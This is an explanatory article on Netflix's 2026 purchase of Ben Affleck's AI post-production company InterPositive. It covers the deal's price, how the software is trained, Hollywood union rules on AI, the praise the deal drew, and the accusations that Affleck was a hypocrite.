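# How Hollywood reacted to Netflix buying Ben Affleck's AI company InterPositive, and what Ted Sarandos said

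## What did Netflix buy, and what does the software do?

InterPositive is a film technology company that the American actor and director Ben Affleck founded in 2022. It makes artificial intelligence (AI) tools for post-production, which is all the work done on a film or series after shooting, including editing, colour, sound and visual effects (VFX). The streaming company Netflix announced on 5 March 2026 that it had bought the firm. Some people in Hollywood and the press welcomed the purchase as an example of artists keeping control of AI. Others called Affleck a hypocrite, or feared for the people who write, act in and finish films. Ted Sarandos, one of Netflix's two chief executives, explained the company's case for AI in film-making to the news outlet Politico.

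Much of that dispute depends on facts about the product, such as how much of the picture the software generates and whose footage was used to build it. Nearly all the public information on these points comes from Netflix and Affleck, whose accounts do not fully agree.

### The deal

InterPositive's whole team moved to Netflix and Affleck became a senior adviser, according to Netflix's 5 March announcement, *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*. Affleck had assembled around 16 engineers, researchers, creatives and producers, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup*, while Bloomberg Law's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) gives a figure of about a dozen employees. The team had worked out of public view for most of the firm's life, and Affleck began showing the product around a few months before the end of 2025. Netflix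 was interested at once, and talks about a sale followed. The tools were meant to work alongside those of outside suppliers and of Eyeline, Netflix's own VFX and research arm.

Affleck and Netflix were already in business together. In January 2026 Netflix released *The Rip*, a thriller in which Affleck and Matt Damon play Miami narcotics officers. In the week of the InterPositive announcement, it also signed a multi-year first-look deal with Artists Equity, the two men's production company. Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026), a report from the public radio network NPR, says the deal gives Netflix the first chance to develop and distribute the pair's future streaming projects. Affleck also joined Netflix as an adviser, so although his descriptions of the software are well informed, he has a stake in how people receive them.

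Netflix had just lost a far larger deal. In December 2025 it had agreed to buy the studios and streaming business of Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO, in a deal NPR valued at $83 billion. On 26 February 2026 Warner's board declared a rival bid from Paramount superior, and Netflix pulled out. Warner formally ended the agreement the next day, and Paramount paid Netflix a $2.8 billion termination fee on Warner's behalf. Several news reports covered the Warner and InterPositive stories together. Netflix was already interested in InterPositive when it still expected to own Warner, which suggests that the purchase was not a substitute for Warner.

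### The price

Netflix gave no price on 5 March. Six days later, Bloomberg reported a price of up to $600 million, one of the largest purchases in Netflix's history, citing unnamed people who knew the terms. According to Bloomberg Law's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026), the cash price was lower, and InterPositive's owners could earn more if the firm met certain performance targets. Netflix declined to comment for TheWrap's *Netflix to Pay Up to $600 Million for Ben Affleck’s AI Company*.

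In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 17 April, Netflix stated that it had completed an acquisition in March for about $587 million in cash. The report didn't name InterPositive, but it is safe to infer that this was the deal, because the month is right, the sum is just below the maximum Bloomberg reported, and Netflix described no other completed acquisition in that report. By 18 July the press was openly linking the sum to InterPositive, as in The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck's AI venture lands $587m Netflix payday after surprise acquisition* (2026). Netflix had filed its next quarterly report a day earlier, according to Equibles' *NFLX · Netflix Inc · Documents*, a list of the company's filings.

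The $587 million almost certainly excludes the performance payments. Netflix described the whole sum as cash, and its cash-flow statement shows that it spent $585.7 million on acquisitions in the three months to 31 March. Nearly all of the money had therefore changed hands within four weeks of the announcement, too soon for InterPositive to have met any serious target. Bloomberg's ceiling of $600 million, if exact, would leave about $13 million for the owners to earn, but it is a round number from unnamed sources, and the true remainder could be larger. Also, when sellers must stay on as employees to collect a later payment, American accounting rules require the buyer to record that payment as salary rather than as part of the purchase price.

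On a GQ podcast in October 2026, Affleck said in passing that the sale had not been for the sum people reported and that he had not been the only owner, according to Europa Press' *Ben Affleck se revela como un entusiasta y experto en inteligencia artificial* (2026). He gave no other figure. He may have been referring to the $600 million, in which case his remark is consistent with the filing. A figure that a listed company reports to its regulator deserves more weight than a passing remark on a podcast. His claim about other owners is easy to accept, since Bloomberg had written of "owners" from the start. Affleck's own share is not public, so the evidence doesn't support headlines that treat the whole sum as his.

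Based on a price of $587 million and a team of 16, Netflix paid about $36.7 million per employee. Using Bloomberg's count of a dozen employees, the figure is about $49 million. That is too much to pay for staff alone, so the price must reflect what Netflix expected from the software, Affleck's name, or both. The outlay was large, but Netflix could afford it. It was roughly a fifth of the fee Netflix had just collected for losing Warner, and about three-fifths of its technology and development spending in the same quarter.

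### How the software works

A video model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the pictures the model produces come close to the footage in the training set. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training on a smaller, more specialised collection to shift the model towards that material. InterPositive's method appears to use fine-tuning twice.

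InterPositive first created its own specialised dataset, which Affleck and his team filmed on a controlled soundstage, working as a full production would. He later told GQ that they shot for about eight months with many cameras. The resulting base model is not specific to any film. According to Netflix's announcement, it is meant to handle problems such as missing shots, incorrect lighting and backgrounds that need replacing. Affleck also wanted its controls to follow the vocabulary that cinematographers and directors already use.

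A production then adds its dailies, the raw footage it shoots each day. Further training on this footage turns the base model into a film-specific one, which TheWrap later called a "mini-model". The model learns the film's sets, costumes, lenses, grain and lighting, and the faces of its cast. The practical benefit is consistency. A general video model may produce a handsome room, but an editor needs the same room as in the previous shot, with the lamp in the same place. Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, told TheWrap that tailoring the model to one production gives control and consistency that other AI tools struggle to offer.

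Finally, an editor or VFX artist picks a shot, asks for a change, looks at the result and adjusts it. In the video that accompanied the announcement, Affleck named the main uses: removing the wires that hold up stunt performers, reframing, shaping the light, improving a background, and getting a shot that the crew missed. These jobs differ a great deal in how much of the picture the software has to invent.

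| Task | What the camera recorded | What the software has to make |
|---|---|---|
| Removing wires | The whole shot, with wires visible | The thin strip of picture behind each wire |
| Relighting | The whole shot, in the wrong light | New brightness, colour and shadow on things already there |
| Reframing | The shot, too wide or too tight | Very little when cropping in; new picture at the edges when widening |
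| Replacing a background | The actors, in front of the wrong place | Everything behind them |
| Supplying a missing shot | Other shots from the same scene | The entire shot |

VFX artists have done the first four jobs for decades with older software and a lot of handwork, so the new tool would mainly make that work faster. The last job is different because automating it could replace a day's work for a crew and perhaps for an actor. When a director finds in the edit that a scene lacks a close-up, the usual remedies are to cut around the gap or to call people back for reshoots and pick-ups, meaning scenes, shots or lines that a production records after the main shoot. A model that can supply the close-up could make that extra filming unnecessary.

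Netflix was keen to distinguish InterPositive's software from text-to-video models, such as OpenAI's Sora and ByteDance's Seedance, which generate new footage from a written prompt. TheWrap presented Seedance 2.0 as the industry's nightmare, a system that could produce a fist fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt from a few typed words. Unlike those systems, InterPositive's software requires a camera, a set and actors, because it builds a film-specific model from the dailies. Fast Company (2026) reported that Affleck founded the company after concluding that the video models of 2022 could not produce Hollywood-grade footage from scratch.

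InterPositive differs from text-to-video tools more in where the work starts than in what comes out. A missing shot supplied by a model is generated video, whether an editor typed a sentence or made a selection on a timeline, and the underlying technique may well be similar. Most current video models start with random noise and clean it up in steps until a picture appears, with text or existing frames steering each step. Netflix published no technical design with its announcement, so it is unknown how closely InterPositive follows that method. Because the tool depends on real footage, its output is tied to a film that people have already shot. This limits what it can do, but less than the phrase "not text-to-video" might suggest.

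### What went into the model

InterPositive's statement about its training data matters more to Hollywood than anything else about the product. According to TheWrap, the firm said it had used no public assets or copy-protected material. Big AI developers have trained models on films, scripts and pictures from the internet without asking the owners, and many artists consider that theft. A model trained without such material would avoid that complaint.

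But the public descriptions of the training do not match. In March, Netflix described a proprietary dataset from the soundstage. TheWrap reported on the day of the deal that the model trained "solely" on the dailies of a specific production, which would exclude the soundstage footage. In October, Affleck told GQ that the eight months of footage had served as last-stage training for open models, which neither earlier account had mentioned. Developers publish open models for others to download and adapt.

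All three accounts can be true if they refer to different stages. InterPositive would have trained an open model on the soundstage footage to make its base model, which is then trained on a film's dailies to make a film-specific one. This is also the most technically plausible reading, because one film's dailies are far too little to train a video model from scratch, and a small team filming for eight months yields little footage compared with the collections used to train the big systems. Starting from someone else's model would explain how a firm this size could train a capable one, which TheWrap wondered about in March given the enormous amounts of data required.

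It would also narrow the claim about clean data. Even if InterPositive trained only on its own footage, its software could still depend on whatever footage the open model's developers had used before, and many developers of open video models do not fully disclose their training footage. Affleck told The Hollywood Reporter, in an interview relayed by AsiaOne's *Ben Affleck explains his 'really simple' approach to using AI* (2026), that he would not use anything that "trains on or has learned from" copyrighted work, and gave this as his reason for making a proprietary dataset. Whether InterPositive's software meets that standard depends on which open models it is built on, and Europa Press's account of the podcast names none. The software would meet it if those models' developers had licensed all their footage, but if they had scraped it, InterPositive's own soundstage data would not fix the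 problem.

Affleck's statements about actors differ in a similar way. In Netflix's announcement, he said the datasets and models deal with film-making techniques "rather than performances". In the accompanying video, he said the tool works because it is "trained on the character that the actor has already built". The first description fits the training on soundstage footage, and the second fits the training on dailies, which contain performances. An actor who hears only the first could misunderstand what the film-specific model contains.

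It is also unclear whether a production's dailies stay in that film's model or are also used to improve the base model for everyone else. Netflix did not explain this in its announcement. Bloomberg wrote that the software "learns as it goes", and Stone said that Netflix would look to willing productions to help refine it.

### What outsiders could check

In March, TheWrap found almost no public trace of InterPositive. One person who regularly works with AI startups had never heard of it and had asked around the field without success. Two others knew that Affleck was working on something but not what it was. The company's LinkedIn page dated from the day of the announcement, and a search for the name earlier that day would have turned up an unrelated animation and effects company in Budapest. Netflix declined to make Affleck or anyone else at InterPositive available for an interview.

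The staff list was more reassuring, because it included people who could plausibly build such a tool. Joe Penna, the chief creative technologist, is a film director who had worked at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Wes Palmer, a creative technology manager, had come the previous July from Eyeline, Netflix's own effects arm, which suggests that Eyeline and the startup had contacts in common well before the sale. But the staff's credentials don't show that the tool works. Specialist coverage also had to rely on the company's statements. Jon Peddie Research, which follows the computer graphics industry, based its account of the first model on what Affleck had said.

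Some of the claims would be hard to check even with access. Affleck said his team had built in "restraints" to protect creative intent, and Stone also praised the constraints, but neither said in the announcement what they prevent. Viewers can't judge the tool from finished films either. When Affleck spoke to Bloomberg in the autumn about *Animals*, his new crime thriller, he acknowledged using AI for many things in it but would not point them out. Fore (2026), in *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs*, quotes him comparing such disclosure to a magician giving away the tricks before the show. That is a fair artistic reason, and VFX houses have long taken pride in work that nobody notices.

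In March, Netflix's Stone told TheWrap that InterPositive's software was not "a fully complete and ready to go tool for every production" and still needed to advance. She added that Netflix would not impose it on anyone and that its use would be "creator-led". Her admission is credible because Netflix had just spent more than half a billion dollars on the company and had every reason to promote its software. People who praised or feared the tool that month were reacting to something that could not yet do everything on Affleck's list for every film, and those who praised it were relying on a description.

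### The unions and their contracts

Hollywood's writers and actors had already fought the studios over AI in 2023. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) was on strike from 2 May to 27 September, and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, from 14 July to 9 November. Both negotiated with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the big studios and Netflix. Their central grievance was pay in the streaming era, but AI became one of the hardest issues to settle, and each union won its first detailed rules on it.

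The AI rules in the writers' 2023 contract protect credit and pay. AI cannot count as a writer, and text it produces cannot count as source material, so a studio cannot have AI draft a script and then hire a writer at the lower rate for a rewrite. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require it, and it must tell them when material it gives them came from AI. The two sides did not agree to ban training AI on guild members' scripts, but the guild reserved the right to argue that such training is unlawful or breaches the contract.

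For actors, the main subject was the digital replica, a computer-made copy of a real performer's face, body or voice. A studio needs the performer's consent to make and use one, and must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. When the actor takes part in making the replica for a film, the studio generally owes pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. The contract also has an exception directly relevant to software like InterPositive's. Studios need no new consent for ordinary post-production changes, such as adjustments for continuity, clarity or visual effects, or where the performance stays substantially as the actor gave it. Removing a wire or correcting the light would normally fall within that exception. Generating a missing shot in which an actor does something he or she never did on set would be much harder to fit within it.

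Neither contract covers editors, camera operators, lighting technicians and other below-the-line workers, whose jobs are closest to what the tool does. Many of them belong to a third union, the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), which negotiates its own agreements. When NPR asked IATSE about the InterPositive purchase, the union said it does not comment on mergers and acquisitions.

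Netflix announced the purchase while it and other studios were negotiating with the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. Those talks had begun in February, and talks with the writers' union, the WGA, opened in mid-March. The writers' contract was due to expire on 1 May 2026 and the actors' on 30 June. Both unions had gone on strike less than three years earlier.

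## Why did some of the press and the industry see it as a good use of AI?

Some of the early coverage was friendly, even though buying an AI company in the middle of those talks could have drawn a hostile reception. TheWrap wrote that Netflix and Affleck had "seemingly found a way to embrace the technology without freaking everyone out". It called the purchase a smart move because Affleck's credibility let Netflix present itself as a safe place to try AI.

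### Who welcomed the deal

Most of the praise was for Affleck rather than the software, which few people had seen. Bryn Mooser, chief executive of the AI studio Asteria, told TheWrap that the deal was "a good move" and Affleck "a good voice of AI". Kimberly Owczarski, who studies media franchises at Texas Christian University, said in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public that Affleck's standing in the industry lends "substantial weight" to his case for using AI responsibly.

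Affleck had earned some of that trust by talking about AI's limits. In January he had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI was unlikely to write anything meaningful and would be a tool, much like visual effects. He had also joined the Creators Coalition on AI, a group with hundreds of Hollywood signatories that accepts the technology but wants people to stay at the centre of the work. According to Gizmodo's *Netflix Taps Ben Affleck to Help Get More Filmmakers to Use AI*, Netflix was now making use of this goodwill. Gizmodo itself had limited enthusiasm, expecting more AI in Netflix productions and hoping Affleck could keep it from being "too cringe".

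The most favourable response came from No Film School, a site for working film-makers. Its article *Ben Affleck’s $600M Bet on AI* said Affleck had "carved out a third path" between people who think AI means the end of the world and people who want to replace everyone with prompts. In *Netflix Buys Startup That Modifies Footage Using AI*, for the technology site Futurism, Tangermann described cautious optimism online, but his only example was a Reddit user who hated "everything AI is doing to the world" but thought this was a good use of it. One comment is poor evidence of public opinion, and Tangermann himself doubted that the deal would calm actors' fears.

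Mooser has a commercial interest. An article on the site techyes noted that Affleck's description of InterPositive sounds a lot like the basic idea behind Asteria. Mooser could have belittled a rival, so his praise carries some weight. But he also gains if Hollywood comes to accept AI from film-makers, and a sale for more than half a billion dollars makes every similar company look more valuable. Owczarski has no obvious stake, but she commented on Affleck's influence and did not assess the tool.

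None of these people called the software "good AI". The closest phrase is in the headline of a critical Bounding Into Comics article, *Is There Good And Bad AI?* In it, Billy Oduory argued that Hollywood's stars condemn generative AI, which threatens them, but accept other kinds that threaten less visible workers. Oduory was wrong to count InterPositive among the other kinds, because its software generates images when it makes a new background or a missing shot.

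At a Bloomberg event in October, Affleck called the use of AI in his film *Animals* "a good example" because it was "a very human movie". The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026) puts the words "of how to use AI ethically" in parentheses inside the first quotation, so a journalist probably added them. The A.V. Club was unimpressed, and remarked that a man who had sold his AI company to Netflix would naturally praise its use in his Netflix film.

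### The case for the tool

The favourable case consists of four claims, and each one answers a common complaint about AI in film:

- A film-maker designed the tool, so technology companies are not forcing a product on an art they don't understand.
- It works on existing footage, so a production still needs a cast, a crew and a set.
- Its makers say they took no copyrighted material, so nobody's work was stolen to build it.
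- The artist decides how to use it, so a machine does not make the creative choices.

If all of this is true, InterPositive's software is more like earlier editing and effects programs than like Sora, and film-makers have about as much reason to accept it as they had to accept digital editing.

The claim about who designed it is well supported. Affleck has been directing films for almost two decades. Moltenbrey reports in *A trusted companion or a wolf in sheep’s clothing?* that Affleck said in Netflix's video he had seen plenty of engineering in early AI video but no artistic knowledge, and worried that the technology would "grow outside of the ecosystem of filmmakers and artists". His experience probably did make the product better. As the techyes article pointed out, no standard of good lighting fits every film, and a director is more likely than an engineer to know that. But a tool that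 suits directors very well can still be bad for other people on the set.

The next two claims are weaker. Existing footage doesn't limit the software much when it supplies a whole shot. TheWrap called the statement about copyright "music to the entertainment industry's ears", but that was in March, before Affleck mentioned the open models, whose developers may not have licensed their footage.

None of the four claims is about jobs, so a reader could accept them all and still believe the tool will put people out of work. No Film School, for example, supported the deal even though it expected some job losses as crews shrink.

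### What do artists control?

The Ankler's *Why Did Ben Affleck Start an AI Company in Secret?* argues that the fight over AI in Hollywood is really about control, including who owns the data. The claim that "the artist decides" could mean that the artist controls the model's training data, the use of the tool on a particular film, or the company that makes it. An artist can have one of these without the others.

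Affleck said in Netflix's video that film-makers who build a model from their own film have and control that model, Moltenbrey reports. TheWrap similarly argued that people who supply their dailies control how powerful and specialised the model becomes. According to Newser's *Netflix Bets Big on Ben Affleck's AI Startup*, Affleck also gave an assurance that this training happens with permission.

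That permission usually comes from the studio or a production company, which owns the footage on most studio films, while the director works under contract. When Netflix finances a film, it will often own both the dailies and the software that learns from them. A famous director who objects will probably prevail, but only through bargaining power. The actors in the dailies don't normally own them either, although their union's contract gives them some say over digital replicas. No outside artist had a say in what went into the base model, because InterPositive chose that material itself.

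Artists have the strongest claim to control over how the tool is used on a particular film. They can reject any result, and Netflix has promised not to impose the software on anyone. But few directors have final cut, the contractual right to decide which version is released, and Netflix approves the budgets of the films it finances. If it agreed to fewer days of pick-ups because software could fill the gaps, the director could still refuse the software but might have no other way to get the shot. There is no evidence that Netflix has done this, but a promise of voluntary use would not prevent it.

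The biggest change the sale made was to the company's ownership. An artist founded and ran InterPositive, though he was never its only owner. Newser reports that Affleck launched it with backing from RedBird Capital Partners, an investment firm, and Variety India, citing Bloomberg, reported that the proceeds were to go to Affleck and the company's investors. Netflix now owns the company and can decide which safeguards stay in the software, what happens to the data and who gets to use the tools. Affleck can advise on these decisions, but his title of senior adviser gives him no veto.

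Netflix plans to offer the tools to its creative partners and does not intend to sell them on the open market, according to Variety India's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Filmmaking Startup InterPositive*. Affleck wrote in Netflix's announcement that he looked forward to giving "the broader creative community" access to the team's work. Under Netflix's plan, a director making a film for another studio would have no access to the tools, which an independent InterPositive could have sold to anyone.

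Bela Bajaria, Netflix's chief content officer, responded to worries about control in the announcement. She said the company's relationship with artists rested on trust and on making sure they have "the power to decide how their films and shows are made". She said new tools should expand creative freedom, not constrain it or "replace the work of ...". She placed Affleck's team in a long tradition of artists who lead the way in using new technology, and said their work would give film-makers more choices, more control and more protection for their vision.

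Her statement is a good answer to the fear that Netflix will dictate how a director uses AI. She also mentioned crews, which most of the people praising the deal did not. But she said nothing about who owns the dailies or the models, and when she spoke about replacing people, she described what Netflix believes tools should do without committing Netflix to it. Most artists have no formal rights over the data or the company, so trust matters especially to them.

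Bajaria also said of the technology in the video, "It's not always about cheaper, it's really about better," implying that it is sometimes about saving money. TheWrap saw savings as part of the appeal for Netflix, which planned to spend $20 billion on films and series in 2026, 10 per cent more than the year before. The same tool will often make a film both better and cheaper, but when the two aims conflict, the company paying for the film has more power to decide between them.

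### The industry's change of tone

Other Netflix executives were just as careful to reassure people. Spencer Neumann, the chief financial officer, told a Morgan Stanley investor conference in the week of the deal, "We're also pro-human." TheWrap thought it telling that a finance chief needed to say so. The remark is too vague to hold Netflix to, but Neumann made it to investors, who might have preferred to hear about savings.

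Executives and some artists elsewhere were using similar language. Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement*, published on 18 March 2026, cites the InterPositive purchase as one sign that the industry had moved from resistance to selective adoption. It also cites Steven Spielberg, who said at the SXSW festival in Texas, "I am not for AI if it replaces a creative individual," but saw value in it "in many disciplines". His condition is similar to Bajaria's but narrower, because he spoke of creative individuals and she had also included crews.

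Albert Cheng, who runs the AI studio at Amazon MGM Studios, told Axios that AI "must be human-centered" and that Amazon would always use human writers, actors and directors. Besides the moral reason, he said a studio needs human input throughout the process to protect its copyright. American law does not protect work that has no human author, so a film made entirely by software would be hard to defend against copying. Cheng's promise is more believable than a statement of values alone, because Amazon would lose money by breaking it completely. But a studio can meet the copyright requirement while employing fewer people than before, and Cheng also said that Amazon could make five films for what it would typically spend on one.

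The evidence shows that it had become easier for a prominent director to say something favourable about AI in public, but Axios went too far in concluding that "what used to be universal fear is now curiosity". Apart from Spielberg, it quoted only Cheng and a technology executive who works with him at Amazon, and both are paid to promote AI. Many artists still opposed AI. Guillermo del Toro said in October 2025 that he would "rather die" than use generative AI, while he was promoting *Frankenstein*, a film he had made for Netflix (Fortune, 2026). Weeks before the InterPositive deal, more than 800 actors, writers and other artists had joined a campaign against AI companies under the slogan "stealing isn't innovation", according to Bounding Into Comics.

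### David Fincher's film

Bloomberg reported on 11 March, in a story on the price of the deal, that David Fincher, the director of *Seven* and *The Social Network*, had already used InterPositive's tools on an upcoming film starring Brad Pitt, according to Asianet Newsable. Tangermann concluded that this was almost certainly the film about Cliff Booth, the stuntman Pitt played in *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood*. Later reports, including *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI* (Landymore, 2026), cite Bloomberg and add no second source.

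Fincher was a strong example for supporters of the deal because he is a famous perfectionist, and few people would suppose that Netflix had pushed a tool on him. He had already chosen to use AI to repair shots, some of them badly out of focus, for the high-resolution remaster of *Seven*. In TheWrap's *David Fincher Details How He Embraced AI to Enhance ‘Se7en’ 4K Remaster*, he calls the experience "really revelatory".

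*The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth* was due in IMAX cinemas on 25 November 2026 and on Netflix on 23 December, according to *David Fincher’s Newest Film Will Premiere in IMAX Before Debuting on Netflix* (Iversen, 2026). Complaints about AI began at the early screenings. The independent film-maker Patrick Tomasso said that "blatant and egregious" AI had overshadowed what could have been a great sequel. According to Landymore, the signs he listed included faces that change in the middle of a scene, odd physics and garbled fine lines. Tomasso was judging by eye, and viewers can mistake ordinary effects for AI. But the film's credits include a "generative consultant", according to The A.V. Club's *David Fincher's openness to AI isn't helping the Cliff Booth AI accusations* (2026).

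Fincher defended using AI in an interview quoted by Yee (2026) in *David Fincher Says He’s No ‘Luddite’ When It Comes to AI*: "Well, it exists. Should we not use it?" On a podcast released on 25 November, he described a future in which he shoots a scene 20 or 25 times with real actors on a real set, then lets AI correct the focus or move a stray hair. The A.V. Club's *David Fincher says AI is great for fixing all the imperfect humans* (2026) describes another use he had in mind: when an actor's best line reading and best physical performance come from different takes, software can change the lips in one to match the words from the other.

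Within days, he expanded his account of *Cliff Booth* from re-recorded dialogue to wigs and eye lines, and then to placing actors in scenes, according to *David Fincher and the Cliff Booth AI Snafu* (Lopez, 2026). Bloomberg's report does not connect InterPositive to any particular shot, so other software may have made the changes that viewers disliked.

The film supports the claim that the artist decides, since by every account Fincher made these choices. But it also weakens the hope that audiences will accept AI as long as a respected artist is in charge. "The artist" can also be ambiguous, since changing an actor's lips or placing an actor in a scene gives the director more control over the film but the actor less control over the performance.

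## Why was Affleck accused of hypocrisy?

Affleck had been running an AI company since 2022. He often talked about AI in public before the sale, and audiences took him for an actor and director with no AI product to sell. Critics later made two complaints, often without separating them. They said he had disparaged a technology he was building himself, and that he had given opinions on AI without disclosing that he stood to make money from it.

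### What Affleck said before the sale

InterPositive was already operating during the 2023 strikes. Moltenbrey pointed out that Affleck was developing an AI tool while his colleagues were striking over concerns about the technology, and that the few people who knew kept it secret.

Affleck gave his fullest account of AI on 13 November 2024 at Delivering Alpha, CNBC's investor conference. According to CNBC's transcript, David Faber asked him whether Netflix might one day make its own James Bond film with artificial actors. Affleck thought it highly unlikely. He called AI "a craftsman, at best", because it learns by imitation and lacks the taste to know when to stop. But he expected it to take over the "more laborious, less creative and more costly" parts of film-making. He said it should eventually cut production costs by 30 per cent, and that studios should respond by making more.

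"I wouldn't like to be in the visual effects business," Affleck said. "They are in trouble." He added that perhaps it shouldn't take a thousand people to render something (turn a digital scene into finished frames).

Gerry Cardinale, whose investment firm RedBird had backed InterPositive, sat beside Affleck and told the audience that AI would make it possible to produce more original content "for half the cost". They had come to discuss Artists Equity, and neither mentioned InterPositive. Affleck came close when he referred to "what I've seen working with AI".

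That same month, Affleck applied for a patent on AI film-making under his legal name, Benjamin Géza Affleck-Boldt. The application projected that the cost of visual effects would fall by about 50 per cent, according to Moneywise's *Ben Affleck says the AI company he just sold to Netflix*, which cites Deadline's reading of the document. So Affleck's own product would help to cause the trouble he predicted for VFX companies.

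The press couldn't tell its readers about InterPositive. Fortune's report on the conference, *Ben Affleck says AI can’t ‘replace human beings making films’* (Berger, 2024), contrasted Affleck with the actor Ashton Kutcher, who had praised Sora. Berger warned that Kutcher had "some skin in the game" because his venture firm had raised money to back AI startups. The article includes no such warning about Affleck, and Berger surely would have added one if aware of InterPositive.

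In January 2026 Affleck appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast with Damon, who called AI "an area of expertise" for his friend. Affleck's view had hardly changed. He said AI would be good at "filling in all the places that are expensive and burdensome", such as making a scene shot closer to home look like the North Pole. He also accused AI companies of exaggerating, saying that talk of AI changing everything within two years came from "people who are trying to justify valuations around companies". By then InterPositive had been showing its product for some months and Netflix was interested, so he was probably discussing the sale of his own AI company.

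In *My Boy's Wicked Smart on AI*, the technology writer Siegler was delighted to hear a film star discuss data-centre spending and the version numbers of OpenAI's models, and asked, "This is an actor, right?" Affleck's knowledge is less surprising given that he had been running an AI company for more than three years.

### The Creators Coalition on AI

Affleck also signed up to the Creators Coalition on AI, which 18 film, television and media professionals had set up by early January 2026. Its founders include the director Daniel Kwan and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* lists its main concerns as consent and fair pay for creative work used in training, protection of jobs, safeguards against deepfakes, and human creativity.

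The coalition recognises the technology's "immense business potential" but warns that deploying it rapidly without shared standards could devalue creative labour, according to a statement quoted in downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*. Gordon-Levitt said the threat came from the "unethical business practices" of many big AI companies, not from generative AI itself, according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026). The owner of an AI company could sincerely support all of that. But the aim of protecting jobs is harder to reconcile with the promise in a patent application to halve the cost of visual effects, since much of that cost is wages.

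### What he said in March 2026

In the video that accompanied Netflix's announcement, Affleck spoke about AI as the founder of an AI company. The caption on a still in Celebitchy's *Netflix buys InterPositive, an AI studio founded by Ben Affleck* reads, "I understand the skepticism because I share it." He said he had seen "a real opportunity and a real authentic danger", and that the tools would bring more episodes of people's favourite shows and "more human work".

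Affleck had told much the same story at CNBC sixteen months earlier, although some coverage presented the later version as a change of mind. He said then that when he first saw AI he thought Hollywood was finished, but after studying it for a long time he decided that "we'll be all right". The promise of more episodes also dated back to 2024, when he imagined two seasons of *House of the Dragon* in a year instead of one.

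### The Ankler's column

Erik Barmack made the accusation on 11 March in a column for The Ankler, an entertainment business newsletter. He described weeks of open letters and full-page advertisements about the danger of AI, then wrote, "Meanwhile, Ben Affleck was building an AI company." He called this a "paradox", arguing that stars were publicly warning that AI could take their jobs while privately investing in technology that might replace them.

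To explain the paradox, Barmack separated three things that people call AI:

- **Generative models**, such as Sora and its Chinese rival Kling, create entirely new images or video. Their developers have often trained them on huge collections of copyrighted work.
- **Production tools** clean up visual effects, adjust lighting, speed up editing or synthesise the dialogue that actors would otherwise re-record after the shoot. Barmack considers these already part of film-making.
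- **Synthetic performances** put an actor's face, voice or movement on screen when the actor is not there.

Barmack wrote that Hollywood directs most of its anger at generative models, while the people who sign anti-AI letters increasingly accept production tools and synthetic performances. He concluded that the industry cares about control and payment, including who licenses an actor's likeness and who gets paid when a digital version of a star does the work, and isn't really trying to stop AI. He saw it quietly building a market in licences for digital likenesses, in which actors might become less like performers and more like intellectual property.

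Barmack's distinction between production tools and synthetic performances weakens the charge of hypocrisy, because a person can dislike Sora and sell lighting software without contradicting himself. But InterPositive's software does not fit neatly among the production tools. It can supply a missing shot, and if an actor does something new in that shot, the result is also a synthetic performance. Barmack described the company's work as relighting, reframing and fixing continuity, which makes it sound less contentious than it is. His point about payment still holds, since an actor whose close-up comes from a model will want to know who gets the money.

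The accusation also fits Affleck less well than it fits some other stars. The "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign placed full-page newspaper advertisements that winter, according to PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026). Bounding Into Comics noted that Affleck had not signed up to the Human Artistry Campaign, the group behind it. In his two long interviews, he had argued that AI would not replace actors or directors, though he expected visual effects workers to suffer.

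### How big was the backlash?

There is little evidence of a large public backlash. Winston (2026) reported in *Backlash against Ben Affleck for sale of his AI company to Netflix*, an article for the Australian trade site Mediaweek, that "online backlash also grew" as people learned about the sale and Affleck's ownership. The article's only example is an Instagram post in which The Ankler promoted Barmack's column. Winston gives no numbers and quotes no film-maker, editor or VFX artist who objected.

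Film workers on the networking site Stage 32 sounded more surprised than angry. In the thread *Ben Affleck Is Betting on AI And Netflix Is All In*, Amanda Toney wrote that "no one saw this coming", and Vital Butinar remarked on how vocal Affleck had been in the past. Timothy Miller expected "a scary time when AI runs editing" but thought films would still need a human touch. Nobody in the thread called Affleck a hypocrite, though only five people took part.

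Jason Fisher, who has run production at Disney+, Paramount TV and AMC Networks, made a more substantial criticism. In a TikTok video on 10 April, he argued that Affleck's omissions mattered more than his statements, according to Moneywise. Fisher expects actors to work on a bare soundstage, with AI adding the backgrounds, extras and lighting later, an approach he calls the "gray stage". Affleck had described something similar in Netflix's video, shooting a film on a stage and concentrating on the performances. He presented it as freedom from technical chores and did not mention the people who do that work for a living.

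There is better evidence of anger in 2024, before outsiders knew about the company. Affleck's remarks at CNBC "set off a firestorm among the rank-and-file in Hollywood", according to The Hollywood Reporter's *For Hollywood, AI Is a Double-Edged Sword*, published that December. Jim Geduldick, a VFX veteran quoted in the article, half agreed with the prediction. He said a film might no longer need a VFX team of 300, but "you'll need a dedicated set of artists to wield the AI". The anger that autumn was about jobs and Affleck's apparent indifference to them, so it wasn't a reaction to his secrecy.

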